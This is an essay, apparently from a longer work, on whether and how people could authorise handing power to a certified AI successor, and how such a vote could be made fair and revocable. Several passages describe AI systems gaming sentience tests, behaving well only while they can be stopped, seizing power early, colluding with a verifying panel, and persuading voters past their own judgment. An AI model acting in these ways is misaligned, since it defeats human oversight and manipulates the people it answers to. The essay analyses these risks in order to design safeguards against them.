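The chiefs who signed the Treaty of Waitangi in New Zealand in 1840 relied on people they trusted to tell them what it said. Captain William Hobson had come to acquire sovereignty for Britain. The missionary Henry Williams and his son translated the English draft into Māori overnight, and the next day Williams read the translation aloud to the chiefs and explained it. In the English text, the chiefs gave the Queen "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty". In the Māori text, they gave her *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, their full authority as chiefs. More than 500 chiefs eventually signed, all but 39 of them on the Māori version.

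William Colenso, the mission's printer, was present and saw the danger. In an account published in 1890, he recalled asking Hobson whether the chiefs understood the treaty, since some he had spoken to did not. Hobson replied that he had done all he could. James Busby, who had represented Britain in New Zealand, then reminded Colenso that Hōne Heke, one of the chiefs, had said the day before that such matters were beyond them and that they must trust their missionaries' advice.

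The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the Crown, examined the first signings of the Treaty of Waitangi in *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti* (2014). It considered both the documents and what British representatives told the chiefs. It concluded that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 did not give up their sovereignty. In its view, they agreed to share power with a governor who would be their equal but have a different role, which included controlling British settlers. The Tribunal did not decide how the Crown later acquired the sovereignty it exercises today. The government responded that the Crown's sovereignty was not in question.

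Heke may have had good reason to trust the missionaries. Williams had lived among Māori for years and seems to have believed that British government would protect them. But by trusting him, the chiefs could agree only to what he described to them. Trust can stand in for understanding the reasons to consent, but people still have to understand what they are consenting to.

The panel would be an adviser, recommending the successor, and a translator, putting into human words what the successor was and what it would do. Voters could let it advise them, but they would need some other assurance that the translation was faithful. At Waitangi, such a check was at least possible, because anyone who read both languages could compare the treaty's English and Māori texts, as the historian Ruth Ross did in an influential 1972 article. No person could compare the panel's summary with its reasoning, though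 people could hold the successor to the plain words of the ballot if they had kept some power over the successor.

### Blind deference

Even trust that rests on good evidence may be the wrong basis for political decisions. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that people do not govern themselves if they have to defer blindly to others. She accepts that citizens must leave many decisions to others, but considers their deference blind when they cannot influence or check those decisions and can only hope that the decisions match what they would have wanted.

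Lafont applies this objection to citizens' assemblies too, at least if their recommendations are supposed to replace the public's own judgment. Supporters say an assembly's members resemble everyone else and are better informed, but after a year of study, their opinions no longer resemble everyone else's. A voter in British Columbia who followed the 146 members of the majority couldn't be sure that she would have joined them rather than the other seven.

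This seems too harsh on that referendum. The voter chose to defer, and only in part, since she could read the assembly's report, listen to its critics and vote no, as 42 per cent did. Lafont herself sees a role for assemblies that start public arguments instead of settling them.

Lafont also thinks that leaving citizens behind won't work in practice, because laws depend on people to follow them and carry them out. A reform that experts impose on an unconvinced public may achieve very little. This practical argument would be much weaker if a successor could carry out its own decisions. But her argument about self-government would then apply more strongly, because a successor that could manage without people's cooperation would have less need to persuade them.

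The vote in the test case might not be blind. A voter could study the panel's record, listen to the human inspectors, and decide that she trusted the panel enough. But her vote would commit her to deferring to the successor on everything afterwards, with no chance to influence or check its decisions. If Lafont is right, a single well-informed act of trust can't make her later deference a form of self-government.

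### Taking someone's word about values

Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence, and most of his examples are factual. The certificate also concerns values, and many people find it strange to take someone's word about those. Bentham's Bulldog notes that people don't usually take expert testimony on non-empirical matters very seriously. He sees this as an obstacle to progress, but it may also be a sign that something is wrong with relying on such testimony.

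Alison Hills defends a view of this kind in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a trustworthy friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes him. Hills accepts that Eleanor might now know that it is wrong. But she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to others or work out what follows in a different case, such as whether she may wear leather. Hills thinks we have strong reasons to seek this understanding, partly because a good person responds to the reasons that make an act right.

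In a handover, this gap would also cause a practical problem. Suppose a voter accepts that the successor has good values because the panel says so. Ten years later, the successor closes every zoo, or creates a billion new minds on Mars. Because she doesn't understand its values, she can't tell whether this is a surprising application of good values or a betrayal of them.

David Enoch replies to views like Hills's in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He imagines having to decide whether to support a war, knowing that he has often judged such matters badly and that a friend judges them much better. If he relies on his own judgment instead of his friend's, he increases the risk that he will help to kill people unjustly. Enoch thinks it would be self-indulgent to impose that risk on others for the sake of his own moral understanding.

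This is a strong argument for listening to the panel, because a voter on the handover would be risking billions of other lives. It seems wrong to vote on instinct just so that her vote expresses her own moral thinking. She can therefore vote responsibly on the panel's advice without moral understanding, if she has good reason to trust it.

But Enoch also needs some way to know that his friend is the better judge. He can check which of them judged earlier wars correctly. A voter could likewise check the panel's verdicts on familiar questions, such as whether slavery was wrong, but not its verdicts on questions where the successor's values went beyond human ones, and those questions provide much of the case for a handover. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that once we have some assurance of the AIs' philosophical ability, we can ask them whether the values they endorse are objectively right or just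 ones they favour. People would still be relying on the AIs' skill at familiar questions as evidence that they are right about unfamiliar ones.

The certificate might avoid part of this problem. Its claim that humanity would endorse the successor's values on reflection is partly a prediction about what people would think, and a voter can treat a prediction as ordinary factual testimony. She would then have to decide for herself whether what people would endorse on reflection is a good guide to how the future should go, but she doesn't need the panel for that.

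Enoch's argument also supports a narrower conclusion than the handover requires. He defers to his friend about one war but still makes the decision himself. He doesn't give his friend the right to take him into every later war, and he could stop listening if his friend began to judge badly.

### The lawgiver who may not rule

Rousseau thought that a people might have to adopt laws without understanding the reasons for them. In *The Social Contract*, he argues that people in any new community would need public spirit and political wisdom to see why good laws were good, but that they acquire these qualities by living under good laws. He therefore imagines a lawgiver of extraordinary intelligence, who understands people's passions without sharing them. The lawgiver can't force anyone to accept his laws or explain them in language that ordinary people understand. Rousseau says that the lawgiver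 must "persuade without convincing", and that the founders of nations did this by claiming that their laws came from the gods.

The panel's position is very similar. Rousseau allows that people can validly accept such laws, but only on two conditions. The people must approve the laws in a free vote, because until then nobody can know that the lawgiver's proposals match the general will. The lawgiver must also have no power to govern, because Rousseau feared that a lawgiver who ruled would shape the laws to serve himself. Rousseau's model is Lycurgus, who gave up his throne before giving Sparta its laws.

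The test case includes the vote. It also keeps the panel out of government, but this achieves less than it did in Sparta, because the panel recommends giving unlimited power to another AI system. The separation would protect people only if the panel and that system were not working together. Rousseau's citizens also keep the power to change even their best laws, so they can learn from living under them and change their minds.

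A lawgiver who pretends to speak for the gods also wins votes by deception, and on Millum and Bromwich's account of consent, such deception can invalidate a permission even when the person understands what she is permitting. Rousseau saw some of this danger, noting that anyone can bribe an oracle or train a bird to whisper in his ear. He thought that only a wise lawgiver's work would last, but that test comes too late for a permanent handover. The panel would have to win people's trust honestly, by telling them that it couldn't explain its reasons, and accept that many voters would therefore say no.

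### The comparison with electing representatives

Bentham's Bulldog argues that people already accept something like a handover when they elect representatives instead of voting on every decision. Most voters don't follow the reasoning behind most laws. If electing a parliament authorizes it to pass laws that voters don't understand, perhaps electing a successor would authorize it to do the same.

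The comparison does show that authorization doesn't require people to share their ruler's knowledge. In 1774, Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament, that he owed them his judgment and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. He later supported freer trade with Ireland and greater freedom for Catholics, which many of them opposed, but they had still authorized him to use his judgment. At the next election, in 1780, he withdrew when he saw he would lose.

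Burke's voters couldn't follow everything he did, but rival politicians could, and they had reason to tell the voters. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, opponents provided verification and elections provided a penalty. Burke also sat in a large parliament, where representatives with other interests could vote against him, and he had to live under the laws he helped to make. The successor would have no term of office, no rival with comparable power, and perhaps no need to live as its subjects did.

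*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* adds that a superintelligent agent could reverse the usual relationship between voters and representatives, because it would understand its supervisors far better than they understood it. Voters can often guess what a politician is up to, just as he can guess what they want to hear.

Bentham's Bulldog also compares a handover to leaving the future to later generations, whose values may differ from ours. People generally accept this and would oppose locking in their own values forever. But no generation chooses a single heir to rule all the others. Later generations arrive gradually, learn from the people before them, and disagree among themselves. Giving many digital minds a vote alongside humans would be closer to the way generations succeed each other than giving one successor permanent control.

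A better comparison may be with a trustee, such as a guardian who manages a child's money. The child needn't have chosen the guardian or understand his investments. Fiduciary theory applies this idea to the state, holding that a government's authority comes from its duty to act in its people's interests. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* considers it the theory most open to a limited governing role for AI. It would let the successor act on reasons that people couldn't follow. But the theory also requires the arrangement to remain revocable, and a guardian normally answers to a court that can examine his accounts and replace him. The successor would answer to nobody, so people would have to trust it as a child trusts a guardian whom no court supervises. Their dependence would also be permanent, whereas a child's ends when she comes of age.

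## How an authorization could be arranged, and how it could fail

A court that supervises a guardian doesn't need to understand every investment he makes, because it can insist on a proper procedure. People who have to judge a handover could protect themselves similarly. Somebody has to write the criteria for a successor, question the verifiers, debate their answers, hold a vote, and decide which powers to transfer first. Anyone who carries out one of these steps can influence the result.

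### Who writes the criteria

The panel can certify a successor only against some standard. AI companies currently write such standards themselves. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to follow a constitution the company wrote. Companies know what they can train a system to do, and a single author can write a more consistent document than a convention can. But Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, objects that a company that picks the principles asks everyone else to trust it with political choices. He proposes that the public draft the document through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and that all of a country's most advanced models be trained on it.

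Abiri accepts that a system's reasoning in particular cases often stays hidden even when its principles are readable. This matters less for the certificate, since voters need to understand what the panel certified more than how it reached its verdict. A greater difficulty is that he wants the document to grow out of a particular political community's shared experience, and humanity isn't such a community. A worldwide convention might agree that a successor must "respect human dignity" only because each delegation understood the phrase differently, and the verifiers would then decide what it meant.

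Some proposals leave the choice of the successors' traits to an algorithm. It could process far more evidence about what people value than any convention could read, and no faction would control the drafting. But somebody would have to decide which evidence the algorithm learned from and what it looked for, and those decisions would be as political as writing the criteria and harder for the public to see. If it learned from historical records, for instance, it might favour ambition over kindness because ambitious people leave more records.

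An algorithm also couldn't settle disagreements about what matters. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça's *Human Extinction and AI* (2024) and Erler's reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), disagree about whether successors need to be conscious. Erler explains that earlier writers such as Hans Moravec thought it could be desirable for AI to replace humanity. Lavazza and Vilaça propose AI successors only as insurance, in case something like runaway climate change or a deadly pandemic wipes people out. They seem to allow that these successors could carry on human beliefs, desires and memories without feeling anything.

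Erler doubts that such a world would be worth much. He asks how many of us would want extra years as a kind of sleepwalker, even if we became brilliant at chess or the piano without being aware of it. He thinks the case for creating successors would be much stronger if they were conscious. If one panel used Lavazza and Vilaça's criteria and another used Erler's, the first might approve a successor that the second rejected, without either panel making a mistake.

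Erler also considers whether people should put this effort into preventing extinction instead. He thinks it is fair to reply that prevention might fail, so having no plan for the worst case would be irresponsible. But he points out that the plan might fail against one of the dangers it is meant to cover, because a hostile superintelligence could stop people from creating successors. A friendly AI strong enough to stop it could presumably save humanity too.

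An insurance policy of this kind would avoid many of the objections to the test case, because the successors would take over only when no people were left to govern. The most dangerous part would be the rule for deciding when humanity was beyond saving, since a successor allowed to make that decision itself could take power early.

### Who questions the verifiers

The successor's developer could question the panel. It knows the system well but wants a favourable verdict. A government may want one too, if it expects to benefit from the successor. An independent office would have less at stake, though it would need the developer's cooperation to examine anything. The office could let both supporters and opponents of the handover submit questions.

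The organisers should publish every question they ask the panel, with every answer. Suppose they can word a question in twenty ways, and the panel has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a bad successor each time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false approval is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). Organisers who published only the answer they wanted could then present a bad successor as approved more often than not. To prevent this, the office could register every question before the panel saw it.

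Publishing the tests in advance creates a different problem, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the gaming problem. In *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch 2024), he warns that an AI system or its designer may learn which features people treat as signs of sentience and produce them for that reason. He would give less weight to any sign that someone may have gamed. The office could therefore publish the criteria in advance for public debate but keep the individual tests secret until the successor had taken them.

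Somebody also has to choose the verifiers, which partly means choosing a moral outlook. In an experiment reported in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026), Engel and his colleagues gave four AI models three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. All four chose to pull a lever to divert a trolley more often than people did. Claude was very reluctant to push someone off a footbridge or sacrifice a patient, but the other three were not.

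The researchers then told the models which moral approach to follow. Gemini adapted fairly easily, while Llama hardly changed its answers. So the organisers couldn't assume that a panel would apply the public's criteria just because they had told it to. They could let each side choose some of the verifiers, and run experiments like Engel's on all of them beforehand. A verdict that every verifier supported would then be more persuasive, although they might all make the same mistake.

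### Who deliberates

Birch suggests that experts decide whether a system is a "sentience candidate" and that a citizens' panel then decide which precautions are proportionate. He calls a being sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. It is a candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. Birch would leave the second decision to citizens because he thinks a democracy should resolve conflicts of value democratically, and that nobody is an expert on how much each value matters.

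His proposal is about protecting beings that might suffer, not choosing rulers. Still, it shows that the case for protecting a successor depends little on the certificate. People could start protecting the successor as soon as human experts saw a realistic possibility that it was sentient, without waiting for an AI panel to prove it. The panel's verdict might replace the experts' work, but citizens would still have to do theirs.

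Birch gives citizens four tests for a proposed response:

- **Permissibility in principle:** could people's shared values ever allow it? Birch would exclude anything that violates an absolute right, such as the right not to be enslaved.
- **Adequacy:** does it reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, by as much as any permissible option would?
- **Reasonable necessity:** does it avoid costs beyond what an adequate response requires?
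- **Consistency:** does it fit with other policies, and does it avoid creating a new threat that might make people want to undo it?

If the aim is to protect a conscious successor from mistreatment, legal rights against deletion and forced labour might be adequate. Permanent power over humanity would then go far beyond what was necessary. It would also do badly on consistency, since people who later wanted to undo it could not. Supporters could reply that the handover has a much larger aim, such as a flourishing future for trillions of beings. Citizens would then have to compare it with other ways of pursuing that aim, including temporary and partial transfers.

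This comparison is useful only if the list includes those alternatives. Birch describes how experts drew up the options for Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly on climate policy, and apparently left out radical ones such as the Green Party's plan for a carbon tax of £500 a tonne. He takes seriously the worry that such assemblies are "expertise laundering", a way of presenting the experts' preferences as the people's. His remedy is to publish the options well before the panel meets and to let outside groups force it to consider other feasible ones. If the only options were a handover this year and a handover in five years, opponents could use this rule to add the option of no handover at all.

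*Sentience and society*, a commentary on Birch's book, argues that his division of labour doesn't sufficiently account for the values that enter into science itself. For example, experts have to decide how likely sentience must be before they call it a "realistic possibility". An influential British government scale uses that phrase only for chances of at least 40 per cent, which Birch thinks is too demanding. An expert who worries mostly about neglecting a suffering being will choose a lower figure than one who worries about wasting money on a machine.

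An AI panel would have to make similar choices, and citizens who couldn't follow its reasoning might never notice them. The organisers could reduce this problem by asking the panel for a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. If it gave the successor a 92 per cent chance of being conscious, citizens could decide for themselves whether that was enough. Birch similarly wants experts to state how confident they are and to use standard terms for probabilities.

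### Who votes, and by what threshold

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, gives the full text. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would stay until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists.

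The statement is about building superintelligence, not about giving it power, but anyone who wants both conditions met before it is built would presumably want at least as much before it is given power. Under this rule, neither scientists nor the public could proceed without the other. The seventy per cent in the test case might count as strong public buy-in. The scientific condition is harder to meet, because no scientist can follow the certificate. Scientists could still agree that the panel had an excellent record, but that would be a consensus about the panel, not about the successor. And if "controllably" means that people can stop the system, a permanent handover would fail the scientific condition however many scientists supported it.

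The statement gives no figures for "broad" or "strong", so people would have to choose a threshold. A simple majority treats voters equally and gives no special protection to the status quo, which matters if digital minds are suffering under it. A higher threshold protects people from a permanent mistake, but lets a minority block a change that would benefit everyone.

The organisers could also require support in different regions of the world. Suppose 80 per cent of voters live in regions where eight in ten vote yes, and the other 20 per cent live in regions where only three in ten do. The handover would win 70 per cent of the worldwide vote (0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30) despite losing heavily in the second group of regions. Requiring a majority in every region would block it, but would also let one small region overrule the rest of the world. A compromise might be to let the regions that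 voted no stay outside the arrangement.

The threshold can be lower if people can end the transfer. For example, the organisers could require two-thirds of voters to start a transfer and half to end it. They could also require a yes in two votes a year apart, which would make it harder for a scare or a clever campaign to decide the question.

A vote can't represent everyone the handover would affect. Birch would let a citizens' panel add members to better represent affected minorities. A panel on the handover could add teenagers, people from countries that rarely influence world politics, and advocates for digital minds. They couldn't consent for the groups they spoke for, but they could raise objections the other members missed.

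### What to transfer first

The organisers could begin with one narrow job whose results people can see. They might let the successor manage the water supply in forty cities while human operators continued to manage it in twenty similar ones. After five years, people could compare shortages, costs and water quality between the two groups. They couldn't make this comparison after a worldwide handover, because no cities would still be under human management.

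If the successor did well in one job, people could give it another. The order would depend on how much harm it could do in each job and how easily people could reverse that harm. Bus timetables could come early, and military command very late, if ever. People should keep some powers throughout, such as running elections, controlling the dismissal process and deciding what the successor does next, because a successor with these powers could make every other limit meaningless.

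German constitutional law offers a model for listing powers. As Engel explains, the state may interfere with someone's freedom or property only if a statute explicitly allows it, and the officials who act must owe their position to a government that parliament chose. Private bodies can sometimes exercise public powers, but this needs an explicit justification, such as their expertise. A staged handover could follow the same rule, so that the successor had only the powers people had specifically given it.

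Each power could expire after a fixed period unless people voted to renew it. Birch thinks people should revisit decisions about sentience both at regular intervals and when important new evidence appears, and the same would apply to these powers. If a transfer continued until people ended it, the successor could stay in power because people neglected to review it. An expiry date would prevent this, but people would have to be able to do the work themselves if a power lapsed. They could check this by running each service without the successor for a week every year. If the water supply failed during that week, for example, they would know that they could no longer take that power back.

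The stages could still lead to full succession, because each would seem a small step from the last. A successor that ran the water supply well would be an obvious choice to run the power grid, and after twenty such choices people might have little left to decide. To make this visible, the organisers could publish a list of all the powers people had given up and ask voters about the whole list every ten years. People also couldn't learn from the stages how the successor would behave once nobody could stop it, since it might behave well only while they could.

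### When approval becomes a habit

The Oversight Committee in the *AI 2027* scenario has full legal control over Safer-4 but no longer objects to anything. A committee that supervised the successor could end up the same way without anyone intending it, if its members approved so many good plans that they came to expect them and stopped reading new ones.

The number of rejections wouldn't show how careful a committee is. Suppose a careful committee catches nine bad plans in ten, a careless one catches one in twenty, and each reviews a thousand plans. If the careful committee receives one bad plan and the careless committee receives twenty, each will reject about one, but the careless committee will let through about nineteen bad plans.

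The organisers could test whether a committee's approval is informative by mixing in plans with deliberate faults. If the committee caught 18 of 20 faulty plans, its approval would be evidence that a plan was sound, but not if it caught only one. Airport security services test their staff in this way by sending fake weapons through the scanners. The method works only as long as people can invent faults that resemble the successor's real ones. Once people can't understand the successor's plans, they can still test whether the committee is paying attention, but not whether it understands those plans.

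Members should also write down their objections before they hear the successor's reply, and somebody should later check who was right. In the scenario, the committee always ended up agreeing that it had been wrong. It had good reason to defer if events then showed that Safer-4 was right, but if the only evidence was that Safer-4 had persuaded the members, Safer-4 may just have been better at arguing.

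### When voters hear the case from AI

Voters could lose arguments in the same way. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was an AI or a human, and they compared the changes in ratings with those of a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

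The human persuaders had a strong incentive to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid to research them. Some debaters later returned after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in attitude (points) | AI's lead (points) |
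|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate experiment, and its other leads come from pooled results. In the first two experiments, no human persuader's individual estimate was higher than the AI average.

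In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

The AI models seem to have won mainly by saying more. They averaged 294 words a message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. When the researchers limited the AI models to human message length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed people's minds more, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people were very bad at telling when a partner had made things up.

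These findings are worrying for the test case. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. Suppose 42 per cent of voters favour the handover at first, every opponent talks to an AI once, and no supporters change their minds. Support would rise to about 70 per cent (42 + 0.48 × 58). This is only a rough illustration, because people may hold firmer views about humanity's future than about British policy, and in a real campaign would also hear from the other side.

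When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This supports holding two votes a year apart, with little campaigning before the second. If support had come mainly from recent conversations with AI, much of it should have faded by then. But the researchers didn't test repeated conversations, and a successor that talked to people every day might keep its influence.

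The organisers could also bar the successor and the panel from private conversations with voters. Both could instead make their case in public documents that critics could answer line by line. To find out how much AI persuasion mattered, the organisers could ask a random group of volunteers to avoid discussing the handover with AI during the campaign. If 45 per cent of this group supported the handover, compared with 70 per cent of similar volunteers who hadn't avoided such discussions, the discussions would account for much of the majority.

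That wouldn't prove AI had misled anyone, because people also change their minds when they learn something true. Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuasion could leave people better informed, if what the AI says is accurate and people can absorb it. In their experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were much less accurate. The researchers also point out that giving both sides the same AI wouldn't make a contest fair if the companies that built it decided which positions it would argue for. The organisers of a handover would have to check that the campaign's AI systems argued as well for "no" as for "yes".

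### Loaded questions and false deadlines

The organisers could ask voters, "Should the certified successor have the powers it needs to end war and disease?" or "Should humans permanently lose the power to decide their own future?" Both questions describe the handover in the test case, but they would probably get very different answers. Before the vote, the organisers could test several wordings on random samples of people. If support varied by twenty points, they would know that many people were responding to the wording.

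Vague questions can also mislead. Birch notes that 99 per cent of Climate Assembly UK supported forests and better forest management, while the parties' plans at the previous general election ranged from 30 million to 100 million new trees a year. Nearly everyone might likewise support "a wise and caring AI to guide humanity" without agreeing on what it should be allowed to do. A ballot should also put each issue in its own question. Somebody who thinks the successor is conscious may want to give it rights but not power, and a single question about both would force her to accept or reject them together.

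Opponents of AI can use loaded language too. A comment on plex's 2025 forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* quotes a poll summary that puts support for the status quo of "fast, unregulated development" at only 5 per cent. People who like fast development might not call it unregulated, though the description may be fair. If the questionnaire used the same words, the 5 per cent partly reflects reactions to the wording.

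Time pressure can do as much damage as a bad question. Suppose the organisers announce that a rival country will hand over power to a worse system within a month. Waiting could be a disaster if this is true, but there may be no time before the vote to find out whether it is. Voters should be suspicious if the people who announce the deadline would gain from a yes, if they can't explain what will happen when it passes, or if the ballot has no option to wait. Even a real deadline supports only a transfer of power that ends when the emergency does.

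People can prepare by settling the procedure before there is a successor to vote on. If they had already agreed on the length of the debate and the rules for emergencies, anyone who wanted to shorten the debate would have to say why in public. Birch defends a similar "run-ahead principle", arguing that rules on sentient AI should anticipate the risks that technology could credibly pose in future as well as those it poses now.

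### What public acceptance can show

Even a fair campaign would show only that most people accepted the handover. In a German experiment described in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020), 572 people judged different ways of deciding the EU's budget, with and without AI. As we have seen, they rejected decisions by AI alone. They thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone, but they rated the process and results about as highly when politicians worked with an AI system.

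This was before most people had used a chatbot, so it doesn't show what they would accept now. More recent work has turned to cooperation between people and AI. For example, *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) concerns the legitimacy of human and hybrid decisions about energy. Engel reports that newer evidence is more mixed than the early findings of a general aversion to algorithms. Attitudes to AI depend on the context, and careful design can change them. He cites a 2026 study by Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach, which found that public decisions seem fairer when they come with reasons.

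That finding shows why acceptance can mislead, since the voters in the test case couldn't tell good reasons from merely plausible ones. Engel adds that governments have always tried to manage how people see them, and that AI could help by tailoring information to each person. Once the successor was in power, high approval ratings might mainly reflect its skill at winning approval.

People may also accept a procedure because they expect to like its result. In a laboratory experiment by Engel and two colleagues, participants earned money by doing a tedious task and paid 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could give up some of their earnings for a say in which organisations received the money, and they paid more when they had more influence. Most of them correctly expected other participants to choose organisations that they themselves found acceptable.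 The researchers concluded that people mainly wanted to send the money where they thought it should go, rather than to support participation for its own sake.

If the seventy per cent accept the vote for the same reason, their approval shows only that they expect a good successor, not that they think a majority has the right to install one, let alone that a majority has that right. We could test this by asking whether they would have accepted the vote if it had gone the other way.

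Low acceptance doesn't prove that an arrangement is illegitimate. Starke and Lünich warn that people may reject an AI system that is fair, open and effective. But if people must authorize the successor, even a mistaken refusal withholds authorization. A high approval rating doesn't grant it, because the rating only measures what people think. People grant authorization by an act such as voting under agreed rules.

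### The test case and a staged version

A staged handover would be slower. If the successor could save a million lives a year, but only with full power, a ten-year delay could result in ten million preventable deaths. People would also still be unable to confirm that the successor was conscious. But staging would let them discover many other mistakes in time to correct them.

| | Test case | Staged, revocable version |
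|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The panel interprets a vague phrase | The public drafts them and debates how the verifiers apply them |
| Verifiers | One panel publishes reasoning that nobody can follow | Both sides choose verifiers, and an independent office publishes every question and answer |
| Deliberation | Voters consider only the certificate | Citizens' panels compare it with alternatives, including refusal |
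| Vote | Seventy per cent say yes once | People say yes twice, a year apart, and regions that say no can stay out |
| Transfer | The successor gets every power at once, forever | It gets one listed power at a time, for a fixed period |
| Withdrawal | People have no way to take power back | Each power lapses unless people renew it, and they practise doing without the successor |
| Signs of failure | People may notice them only after it is too late | Reviewers miss planted faults, practice weeks fail, or support falls when the campaign ends |
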